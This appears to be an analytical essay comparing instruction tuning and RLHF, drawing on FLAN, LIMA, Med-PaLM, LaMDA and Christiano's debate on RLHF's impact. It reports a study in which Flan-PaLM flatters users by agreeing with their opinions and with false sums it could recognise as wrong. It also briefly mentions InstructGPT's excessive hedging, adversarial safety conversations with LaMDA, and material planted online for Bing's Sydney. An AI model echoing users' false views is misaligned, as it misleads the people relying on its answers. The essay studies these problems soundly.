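The three-letter example makes supervised training look worse than it is. A real dataset has thousands of answers, and a model trained on many kind letters will probably become less likely to write a blunt one, even if no example marks a blunt letter as wrong. Goldberg (2023), in an essay on why language models need reinforcement learning, calls the argument from many valid answers intuitive but unconvincing, because supervised training works well in practice.

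Imitation is still limited because, with enough data, the supervised objective pushes a model to write each kind of answer, including careless ones, as often as the people in the dataset did. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that imitation depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

The same paper adds that errors can build up, because a model trained only to continue good answers is never trained to continue its own flawed ones.

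Goldberg finds another argument more persuasive, which he credits to John Schulman of OpenAI. Suppose the training data pairs a factual question with the correct answer. If the model already knows the answer, it learns to use its knowledge, but if it doesn't, it learns to answer confidently anyway and may do the same with other questions. Reinforcement learning can instead penalise a wrong guess more than an "I don't know". The problem applies directly to FLAN, whose closed-book datasets pair trivia questions with answers regardless of what the model knows.

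RLHF reduces this problem only if the judges notice the errors. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to tasks such as summarisation, where everything should come from the prompt, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it also accepted false premises, and offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues also found that it hedged too much on simple questions, probably because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

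### A thousand good answers

If the main problem with FLAN's data is that it contains the wrong kind of answer, a small number of the right kind might be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Most were popular posts from question-and-answer sites and other online communities, or articles from wikiHow. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers in the style of a helpful assistant. Only 50 examples came from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, the source of most of Flan 2022's tasks.

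They then collected 300 new prompts and asked crowdworkers to compare LIMA's answers with those of other models. The crowdworkers rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with Davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. In a separate check of 50 answers, the researchers judged half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked.

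Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it a style for talking to users. Hewitt and colleagues found that training on poems alone can make a model follow requests for recipes, which fits this conclusion well. The result for Open Assistant also fits it well.

More than half of LIMA's training data had already been selected through votes, a kind of preference test, so LIMA is weaker evidence against training on preferences than it first appears. The 400 examples from Stack Exchange were top answers with at least 10 votes, and the 150 stories from Reddit were among the most upvoted posts. LIMA and Davinci-003 also have different base models, so comparing them can't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA.

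People's preferences are also an imperfect measure of answer quality. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on the LIMA data with one trained on 1,000 maths examples. On school maths problems, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers overall, even though many of them were wrong. Flan has the opposite problem, because training on its data produces short, correct answers that score well on exams but poorly in side-by-side comparisons.

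### Agreeing with the user

An assistant should also be willing to disagree. Sycophancy is the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. One common explanation is that preference learning rewards it, because people like answers that match their views. But Flan-PaLM was sycophantic without any preference learning.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested PaLM and Flan-PaLM on questions with no agreed answer in politics, philosophy and language research. Each prompt described a user and the user's opinion, then asked for the model's. At 8 billion parameters, Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than PaLM did. Larger models also repeated it more often than smaller ones.

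The researchers then tested the models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With no opinion in the prompt, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the prompt came from a supposed mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too, even though they could evidently recognise the error.

Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest that the Flan data doesn't teach a model to distinguish a user's opinion from a user's instruction. Another possible reason for the higher rate on the opinion questions is that tuning made the small model better at working out which option matched the user's view. They suggest something similar about larger models. That improvement wouldn't explain why models that could reject a false sum changed their answer.

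The researchers addressed this with more supervised training. They took statements from 17 public datasets, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added a user who agreed or disagreed with each statement at random, which didn't change the correct answer. After 1,000 training steps, Flan-PaLM repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often, depending on its size. The larger models rejected the false sums almost every time, but the smallest got worse and accepted all of them.

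The method worked only after the researchers removed statements that the model couldn't judge correctly without seeing the user's opinion. This bears on Goldberg's argument because it shows that developers can test what a model knows and choose supervised examples accordingly. RLHF doesn't reliably reduce sycophancy either. Wei, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic in which RLHF failed to reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it, though they found that ChatGPT and Bard were not noticeably sycophantic in their own early tests.

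### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues measure the computation used to train their models in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or about $8.6\times10^{19}$ operations. The figure for Flan-PaLM is an estimate based on Wei and Tay's report that instruction tuning used 0.2% as much computation as pre-training.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
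|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Training InstructGPT with RLHF | 60 | 1.6% |
| Tuning PaLM on Flan 2022 | About 60 | 0.2% |

InstructGPT's RLHF took about 12 times as much compute as its tuning on demonstrations, but both used very little compared with pretraining. Flan-PaLM's tuning took about as much compute as InstructGPT's RLHF, on a model three times the size. Google therefore didn't save much compute by leaving out preference learning.

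Flan took less new human work than InstructGPT because other researchers had already done most of the work on its datasets and published the results. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs to learn from and ranking nine gives 36, so the data contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Longpre and colleagues give the scarcity of public human feedback data as one reason for leaving such data out.

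### Preference training in 2026

Developers now usually treat supervised and preference training as separate stages. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, explains that supervised tuning teaches a model how to respond but not which responses are better. According to Yang, most open models use DPO for the preference stage because it is much simpler than reinforcement learning.

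*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model after pretraining, keeps an RLHF stage for open-ended requests, where no program can check whether an answer is right. The developers took prompts from a public dataset and used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers, without collecting new human judgments. They also added a length penalty because earlier stages had made the answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful.

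They left out prompts that tested whether the model could follow detailed instructions, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met all the conditions.

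## Flan-PaLM's answers to medical questions

In December 2022, Singhal and colleagues reported that Flan-PaLM had set a record on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, by answering 67.6% correctly. Clinicians also judged its longer answers to health questions from the public, and found that only 61.9% agreed with the scientific consensus and almost half left out something important. The study tested Flan-PaLM's free-form writing in much more detail than Google's comparison with PaLM did.

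### The exam score

One MedQA question describes a 65-year-old man with stiff limbs, a shuffling gait and a tremor that gets worse at rest. An antiviral drug relieves his symptoms, and the model has to pick the drug from five options. Flan-PaLM chose amantadine, with the explanation that levodopa also treats Parkinson's disease but isn't an antiviral.

Flan-PaLM scored its record 67.6% on four-option questions, using self-consistency. The score hardly changed when Singhal and colleagues repeated the test four times, but it was 62.0% on a harder version with five options. Google Research describes Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM with extra medical training, as the first AI system to exceed the exam's pass mark of about 60%, although it was Flan-PaLM that scored 67.6%.

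Exam questions include the relevant details and list the right answer among the options. When someone asks "Is blood in phlegm serious?", the model has no options to choose from and lacks those details, so it has to work out what the person needs to know.

### How clinicians and laypeople rated the answers

The team chose 140 questions from three datasets. A hundred came from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common web searches such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" Another 20 came from LiveQA, a set of questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and 20 came from MedicationQA, a set of questions about drugs.

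Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians each answered all 140 medical questions. Nine other clinicians in the US, the UK and India then rated the answers without knowing their source. Each answer went to only one of these clinicians, who rated it using 12 questions about its accuracy, completeness and possible harm. Five people in India with no medical background also rated how helpful the answers were.

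The prompts included example questions with answers, so this did not test how well instructions alone could steer Flan-PaLM. One prompt included an instruction to give "useful, complete and scientifically-grounded answers", but most of its six example answers were one to three sentences long, which may have made Flan-PaLM's answers shorter.

The last column of the table, calculated from the ratings, shows how much of the gap between Flan-PaLM and the clinicians Med-PaLM closed.

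| Rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 99% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% | 99% |
| Leaves out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 88% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% | None |
| Shows correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% | 89% |
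| Helpful, according to laypeople | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% | 65% |

These figures are from the version that Singhal and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2023. The introduction to their 2022 preprint gives different rates of potential harm, 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for clinicians, but its results section has the same 5.9% and 5.7% as the journal. The difference is about one answer in 140.

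The clinicians saw signs of correct comprehension in 90.5% of Flan-PaLM's answers, and the laypeople thought that 90.8% addressed the question. Omissions were a bigger problem. The clinicians considered 29.7% of the answers potentially harmful, but found incorrect or inappropriate content in only 16.1%. At least 13.6% were therefore potentially harmful without containing anything wrong, presumably because something important was missing. According to the preprint, 11.0% of Flan-PaLM's answers could have led to severe injury or death, compared with 1.7% of Med-PaLM's and 1.1% of the clinicians'.

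Google had tuned Flan-PaLM mostly on short answers, which might explain the omissions in its long ones. But the team did not collect ratings of the untuned PaLM's long answers, so the study can't show whether the Flan training made long answers better or worse.

### Instruction prompt tuning

To make Med-PaLM, the team trained a short prefix for Flan-PaLM's prompts and left the model itself unchanged. They call this instruction prompt tuning, and they chose it over fine-tuning the whole model to save computing and clinicians' time. Singhal and colleagues describe the steps:

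1. They took questions from the same three datasets and asked five clinicians in the US and UK to write model answers. The clinicians dropped any question they felt they couldn't answer ideally, for example because nobody knows the answer.
2. They froze all 540 billion of Flan-PaLM's parameters.
3. They created 100 vectors of random numbers, each with 18,432 numbers, like PaLM's own vectors for tokens.
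4. They placed these vectors in front of the ordinary prompt, which contained an instruction, solved examples or both, followed by the question.
5. They adjusted the vectors to make the clinicians' answers more likely, over 200 steps with 32 examples each.
6. They tried six combinations of training settings. A clinician ranked the resulting answers to some other questions, and the team kept the version that did best.

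This is a variant of the prompt tuning that Wei and colleagues had used to compare FLAN with its base model. They trained separate vectors for each task, whereas Med-PaLM uses one set for all three datasets, and the written prompt specifies the task. The vectors contain 1.84 million trainable numbers, about one for every 290,000 frozen parameters.

The preprint reports 40 training examples, and the journal version reports 65. The higher number is probably right, since Google later trained Med-PaLM 2 on 64 long answers to questions from the same datasets. In 200 steps, the team would have used each example about 100 times if there were 65, or 160 times if there were 40.

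This is far too little data to teach a model much medicine. In a separate experiment, the team trained a prefix on multiple-choice questions, and the model scored 67.2% on MedQA, about the same as Flan-PaLM without one. Yet the examples raised the share of long answers with correct medical knowledge from 76.3% to 95.4%. Flan-PaLM evidently had much of this knowledge already, and the examples got it to include more of it in its answers. The share of answers with incorrectly recalled facts changed less, falling from 23.1% to 16.9%, compared with 3.6% for clinicians.

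One of the test questions was "Does stress cause nosebleed?" The clinician answered that stress can raise blood pressure, a common cause of nosebleeds, and the rater found this incomplete. Med-PaLM's answer also mentioned blood pressure, stated twice that stress can affect clotting, and advised anyone with frequent nosebleeds to see a doctor.

Med-PaLM's answers had a slightly higher rate of incorrect content than Flan-PaLM's, 18.7% compared with 16.1%. The team suggests this is because longer answers leave less out but have more room for mistakes. The difference is only about four answers, though, so it could also be chance.

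The raters may have favoured longer answers, as GPT-4 seems to when it judges AlpacaEval, but length can't have been their main concern. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) gives a median length of 565.5 characters for Med-PaLM's answers and 337.5 for the clinicians', yet the clinicians' answers scored better on every measure in the table.

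### How far the result extends

The team trained Med-PaLM on demonstrations, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They used preferences only in step 6, where the clinician's ranking helped them choose between finished versions. Supervised training on a few dozen answers therefore closed nearly all of the gap with clinicians on consensus and harm, and much of it on completeness, although the test suited Med-PaLM in some ways.

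The most important limitation is that the training and test questions came from the same three datasets. The team made sure no question was in both sets, but a prefix trained on answers to common health searches should do well on other common health searches.

The follow-up paper by Singhal and colleagues includes a harder test of 240 questions written to draw out harmful or biased answers. Most concern health inequality, and some cover subjects such as suicide and medical misinformation. Physicians judged that 58.5% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with the consensus and that 38.1% could lead to harm. Both results are slightly worse than Flan-PaLM's on the ordinary questions.

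One of these questions is why breast cancer mortality in the US is about 40% higher among Black women than among non-Hispanic White women, although Black women get the disease less often. Med-PaLM's answer mentioned later diagnosis and more aggressive cancers but not unequal access to health care.

The harder questions may explain much of the drop, and the paper reports no ratings of clinicians or Flan-PaLM on the same set. Still, matching clinicians on 140 common questions does not show that a model would match them on harder ones.

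The ratings are also imprecise. Each of the 140 answers received only one rating, so the 95% confidence interval for Med-PaLM's agreement with the consensus runs from about 88% to 97%. Med-PaLM could be several points worse than clinicians without the study detecting it.

Some of the ratings are also hard to reconcile. The clinicians who rated the answers found incorrect content of great clinical significance in 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, yet thought only 5.9% could cause any harm. They also said there was no consensus on the question for about 19% of Flan-PaLM's answers, but for at most 5% of the clinicians' answers to the same questions. Whether there is a consensus on a question doesn't depend on who answers it, so the quality of an answer probably affected how the raters saw the question.

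In the follow-up study, three physicians rated each new answer, and their agreement was good or very good on all 12 questions. This is somewhat reassuring, although raters agree more easily when nearly every answer gets a good rating. The lay ratings look less stable. The first panel judged that 94.4% of Med-PaLM's answers addressed the question, but the figure in the follow-up paper is 73.6% for the same set of questions.

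None of this casts much doubt on the improvement from Flan-PaLM to Med-PaLM, since differences of 24 to 32 points on consensus, harm and omissions are too large to be chance. It is less clear how far the result applies outside medicine. The clinicians mostly judged whether an answer was correct, complete and safe, and a few good examples can show a model what a complete answer includes. Judgments of a story or a joke depend more on taste, and the study didn't test those. It also tested only single questions, whereas a doctor would often ask about other symptoms first.

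### Med-PaLM 2 and the position in 2026

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023. It used a new base model, PaLM 2, and this time the team fine-tuned the whole model. The training data had 193,000 multiple-choice questions and only 64 long answers, but the team repeated the long answers so that they made up 25% of the mixture. The main version scored 85.4% on MedQA, and a version trained only on exam questions scored 86.5%.

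Singhal and colleagues also had physicians compare Med-PaLM 2's answers with other physicians' answers to 1,066 consumer questions. The raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers on eight of nine measures. For example, they thought its answer better reflected the medical consensus in 72.9% of cases and the physician's in 11.8%, with the rest tied. On the ninth measure, they found inaccurate or irrelevant content more often in Med-PaLM 2's answers. Med-PaLM 2's answers were more than twice as long as the physicians', and the team acknowledges that this may have improved their ratings.

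Med-PaLM 2's medical training was again supervised, so the model is further evidence of what demonstrations can do. However, the new base model must account for some of the improvement, and the study didn't separate its effect from that of the medical training.

By 2026, exam questions were no longer useful for comparing the best models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Newer tests look more like conversations. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes HealthBench, for which 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate marking scheme for each conversation. Some HealthBench conversations are based on HealthSearchQA, the dataset that supplied most of the questions in the Flan-PaLM study.

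Bean and colleagues tested how ordinary people fare when they use these models. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group, and were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

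Part of the problem was that people left out information the model needed, as they did in the first message of 16 out of 30 sampled conversations. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Exam scores would be a poor test of this, because in several cases a model scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the conditions in a scenario, while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario itself.

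## How independent the work was, and what it implies about RLHF

Google's researchers made the Flan models without preference learning, while OpenAI's RLHF came largely from people working on AI safety. Some critics in that field think RLHF did harm by making language models useful enough to sell, which sped up the development of dangerous ones. If instruction tuning would have led to similar assistants anyway, RLHF made less difference than those critics fear.

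### Where the idea for FLAN came from

Wei and colleagues credit Maarten Bosma with the original idea and first version of FLAN. Kelvin Guu proposed grouping tasks into clusters and holding one out for each test. The team wanted to improve zero-shot performance so that language models could reach "a broader audience". Safety doesn't seem to have motivated the project. The team mentions reducing bias only as possible future work, though it warns that a model requiring less expertise to use could increase risks as well as benefits.

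The current version of the FLAN paper cites InstructGPT, but Wei and colleagues must have added the citation later, because OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, six months after FLAN. They cite it as another large model that follows instructions, not as a source for their method. OpenAI's customers were using early versions of InstructGPT before the paper came out, so people at Google could have heard of it by then, but nothing in the FLAN paper suggests that they borrowed from it.

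FLAN was independent of RLHF, but it did depend on OpenAI's work on GPT-3. Wei and colleagues set out to fix GPT-3's poor performance when it was given no examples, and they took their baseline prompts and many of their tests from the GPT-3 paper.

The Natural Instructions team had fine-tuned a model on written instructions about five months before FLAN, and OpenAI had been training language models on people's preferences since 2019. Longpre and colleagues therefore give Google too much credit when they write, in a February 2023 blog post, that FLAN introduced instruction tuning and that later projects, including InstructGPT, extended it. OpenAI knew about FLAN by the time it published InstructGPT, but it used the FLAN data to train a separate model for comparison, not to train InstructGPT.

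### How Google tuned LaMDA for conversation

FLAN had much closer ties to LaMDA, the conversation model that Google built from the same base model. Bosma, Vincent Zhao and Quoc Le worked on both. Wei and colleagues also thank Daniel De Freitas, one of LaMDA's developers, for helping start the FLAN project and giving them computing resources.

Unlike the FLAN team, the LaMDA team trained their model on people's judgments of its answers. They did this without reinforcement learning, as *LaMDA* describes:

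1. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model on any topic, and another 8,000 to test its safety. In some of the safety conversations, they deliberately tried to get it to break the rules.
2. Other crowdworkers judged the replies. For quality, five people decided whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. For safety, three people checked it against a list of rules.
3. The team fine-tuned the model to predict these ratings, so that the same network could both write replies and score them.
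4. In use, the model writes several possible replies, discards any with too low a safety score, and gives the user the best of the rest.
5. The team also used the scores to pick 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of dialogue in the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model to write replies like these.

The model ranks the replies that pass the safety check with this formula, where each $P$ is the probability that the model gives to a favourable rating:

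$$\text{score}=3P(\text{sensible})+P(\text{specific})+P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose a user writes "I love Eurovision". The reply "Me too" makes sense but would fit almost any conversation, so it might get probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, for a score of 3.0. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" might get 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20, for a score of 3.8, so the model would choose it. (The probabilities are invented, but the two replies come from the paper.)

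LaMDA's scoring serves much the same purpose as the reward model in RLHF. RLHF trains the model to write high-scoring answers, while LaMDA writes several answers and discards most of them. This takes more computation per reply but avoids reinforcement learning.

LaMDA also learned from people's corrections. Crowdworkers looked up the model's factual claims and rewrote its replies to match what they found, and the team trained the model to imitate them. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model's first draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That is very unlikely, because Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. The model ran two searches and rewrote the reply to say instead that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

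After this training, crowdworkers judged 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible, and they could trace 73.2% of its replies about the outside world to a known source. Making the model bigger without fine-tuning had done little for safety. The team describes its safety work, "at a high level", as a process for aligning AI with human values, so Google's work on a conversational model was partly motivated by safety too.

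### What Flan 2022 took from InstructGPT

The case for independence is weaker for the 2022 models. By then Google's researchers had read the InstructGPT paper closely, and Longpre and colleagues call its mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts an "underappreciated" design decision. OpenAI hadn't tested how much the mix helped, so Longpre and colleagues tested this themselves. They found that it was an important part of the Flan recipe.

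This influence has little to do with RLHF, though, because mixing prompt formats requires no preference data. Google had already trained a few-shot version of FLAN in 2021 and might well have combined the formats without OpenAI's example.

Longpre and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out human feedback data. First, little of it is public, and what exists may be specific to one model. For instance, people's comparisons of GPT-3's answers mostly concern the kinds of mistakes GPT-3 makes, and T5 may make different ones. Second, instruction tuning already improves answers to open-ended requests while raising scores on ordinary benchmarks, some of which RLHF had lowered.

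Neither reason is an argument that RLHF doesn't work. Longpre and colleagues call human feedback "likely additive" to instruction tuning, meaning that a model would probably benefit from both, but they didn't test this.

The Flan researchers wanted to know how far a model could get without expensive ratings or demonstrations, partly to help researchers outside the large companies keep up. This was a stricter test than doing without RLHF alone, because the Flan models also did without the kind of written answers that OpenAI paid for. A company that wanted to build an assistant would have had no reason to accept that restriction.

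### What Google released

Google released Flan-T5's weights, so anyone could download and run models with up to 11 billion parameters. It did not release Flan-PaLM or the earlier FLAN. The largest public Flan model was about a fiftieth the size of the best Flan model.

In early 2023 Google also released the code for building the Flan 2022 data, which has about 15 million examples, and later projects such as *Orca* reused the data. In their blog post, Longpre and colleagues recommend Flan-T5 mainly as a starting point for people who want to fine-tune a model for one task. They argue that pretraining and instruction tuning happen once, while other people may fine-tune the result millions of times, so a model that learns faster saves a lot of energy overall. This is a sensible use for Flan-T5, but it is very different from offering the public an assistant.

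Google chose LaMDA for its own chatbot, Bard, which it introduced in *An important next step on our AI journey* in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. The first release was to use a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, a much smaller model that needed less computing, so Google could offer it to more people. Wei and colleagues had already listed the cost of serving a 137-billion-parameter model as one of FLAN's limitations.

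A likely reason Google preferred LaMDA to a small Flan model is that LaMDA had been trained on conversation and on people's judgments of its replies, while the Flan models had been trained mostly on benchmark tasks. Cost doesn't explain the preference. If the difference in training does, Google's choice of product suggests that public datasets weren't enough.

### The argument that RLHF made little difference

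Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he answers people who think this work did more harm than good. He first wrote about the approach in 2015. He wanted to solve harder problems, such as judging an AI's actions when people struggle to evaluate the consequences, and thought researchers needed to get the simple version working first.

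Christiano argues that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time, because imitation learning (supervised training on good answers) "works nearly as well". He expected RLHF to matter more later, but thought other people would have developed it by then. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

A commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, which they attributed mostly to RLHF. In the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, they estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues. He thought it took off because it was easy to use, it worked as a conversation, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

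Christiano is right about assistants only if someone would have developed instruction tuning without RLHF and collected suitable answers to train on. The resulting model would also have had to be good enough to use and safe enough for a company to release.

### Would instruction tuning have existed?

The evidence for this is very good. Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0 came from different groups in 2021, and none of them used preference learning.

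The best objection is that without an interest in RLHF, GPT-3 might have come later, and so might FLAN, which was a response to it. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI had helped to build GPT-3. Dario Amodei, Christiano's manager there, has said that OpenAI scaled up its models because the smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Christiano thinks that the involvement of safety-minded people in training language models is a bigger argument for harm than RLHF is.

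Still, Google had trained T5 with 11 billion parameters in 2019, and that model was large enough for T0. If GPT-3 had come later, instruction tuning would probably have come somewhat later too, but it's hard to see how the delay would have prevented it.

### Would anyone have collected the right answers?

FLAN is surprisingly weak evidence here. Google's team relied on existing datasets in both 2021 and 2022, and people preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 2021 data 78% of the time. Assistants would have been worse if FLAN's kind of instruction tuning had been the only kind.

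LaMDA is better evidence, because its team did pay people to talk to the model and correct it. The amount of data needed was also modest, as OpenAI's demonstrations and the few dozen answers used to tune Med-PaLM show, so any large company could have afforded to collect it.

Effort was an obstacle as well as money. The critic argues that good supervised data would have been a much "greater pain" to produce than preference data, since RLHF lets a company train for almost anything that people can judge. Christiano replies that OpenAI used supervised data as well, and that it gives finer control over what a model does. Both points can be true, because writing the ideal answer shows a model exactly what to do, but it takes longer than choosing between two existing answers and requires a writer who can produce a good one.

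Later successes such as LIMA and Open Assistant show that supervised data can work well, but they are weaker evidence about what would have happened without RLHF, because their creators had already seen ChatGPT and knew what kind of assistant they wanted to build.

### Would the answers have been good enough?

The replies to Christiano are largely about two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano considers the difference between them modest. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days found that the big improvement came with text-davinci-002, while the gains from the next version were "decidedly less clear". Another found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue.

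These are impressions, and the models may have differed in other ways, including pretraining data. Supervised tuning alone probably doesn't fully explain the larger jump to text-davinci-002, because that model started from GPT-3.5, a better base model than GPT-3.

A more important complication is that, according to one commenter, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on model-generated answers that human reviewers had given the highest ratings. This is supervised training, since the model learns to imitate a fixed set of answers, but the reviewers' ratings determine which answers go into the set.

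The effect can be large. Suppose a model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p(y\mid x)$, and reviewers give that answer top marks with probability $a(x,y)$. If the model learns to imitate the top-rated answers perfectly, its new probabilities are:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,a(x,y')}$$

Take the model from the Santa Claus example that wrote a kind letter only 30% of the time. If reviewers give top marks to 90% of kind letters and 10% of blunt ones, 79% of the letters they select will be kind. After a second round of writing, rating and training, the model would write kind letters 97% of the time. It needs neither a reward model nor a reinforcement learning algorithm to get there. (Some of the commenters would call this procedure a type of reinforcement learning anyway, and others objected.)

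So "without RLHF" can mean different things, depending on what else a company gives up:

| Model | People wrote answers for it | People judged model answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, Flan-T5, Flan-PaLM | No | No | No |
| LaMDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | Yes | No |
| InstructGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano's claim looks reasonable if reinforcement learning is the only thing removed. LaMDA and text-davinci-002 were capable models, although a commenter points out that some of the answers used to train text-davinci-002 may have come from an earlier RLHF model.

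The claim is much harder to defend if people's judgments are removed too. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with OpenAI's demonstration model, which was itself partly shaped by preferences. A demonstration model would still have been useful to many people, but calling it nearly as good seems too generous.

### Would a company have released it?

An assistant that answers well on average can still embarrass its owner. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, which became notorious for aggressive replies. The critic calls Sydney "economically unviable" and, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, takes this as evidence that supervised training wasn't an adequate substitute.

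Sydney is a poor test of supervised training, even if the guess is right. Another commenter points out that it repeated itself a lot, which neither text-davinci-002 nor early LaMDA did, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. Sydney could also search the web, and some users put material online for it to find, a problem ChatGPT didn't face at the time.

A more careful objection is that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. That would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to launch a model. Supervised training can also prevent many bad answers, as training LLaMA on the Open Assistant data did in a test for hateful text. But that test used a fixed set of prompts, and the public keeps trying new ones until one produces a bad answer.

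LaMDA's filter was another way to stop bad replies, and it worked reasonably well. Google described it in January 2022, about ten months before ChatGPT came out, but didn't launch Bard until OpenAI had shown how popular a chatbot could be. Google may not have trusted the filter enough, or it may have had business reasons to wait.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that the training method wasn't the only thing holding assistants back. Developers could use text-davinci-002 from about March 2022, but it caused far less excitement than ChatGPT did. The free chat page evidently mattered, and OpenAI could have built one for a supervised model.

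### Would someone else have developed RLHF?

Even if a good assistant required RLHF, other researchers might have invented it a little later, and Christiano thinks this was very likely. His example is John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so he would have had the skills and a reason to combine the two fields.

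The critic replies that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI employees. DeepMind had in fact trained a dialogue model on human feedback by 2022, but this is weak support for Christiano's argument because Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind. The main groups using RLHF were therefore connected, and there is little direct evidence that anyone arrived at it independently.

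On the other hand, researchers rarely reinvent a published method. LaMDA's team already had most of the pieces, including human ratings, a model that predicted them, and a way to choose better answers using its predictions. Training LaMDA to give answers with higher predicted ratings would have been a fairly natural next step.

Without RLHF, useful assistants would probably still have arrived within a year or so of ChatGPT, though they might have been less reliable and needed more filtering. Most of the evidence for this comes from LaMDA and text-davinci-002, which both learned from people's judgments. FLAN adds evidence that companies would have trained models to follow instructions anyway, but it isn't evidence that they could have made good assistants from public datasets alone.

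If that is right, RLHF research did less to speed up AI than its critics think, but it also deserves less credit for making assistants helpful. Christiano's defence doesn't depend on that credit, because he mainly values RLHF as a foundation for research on harder problems. We can't tell from the Flan models whether it has served that purpose.
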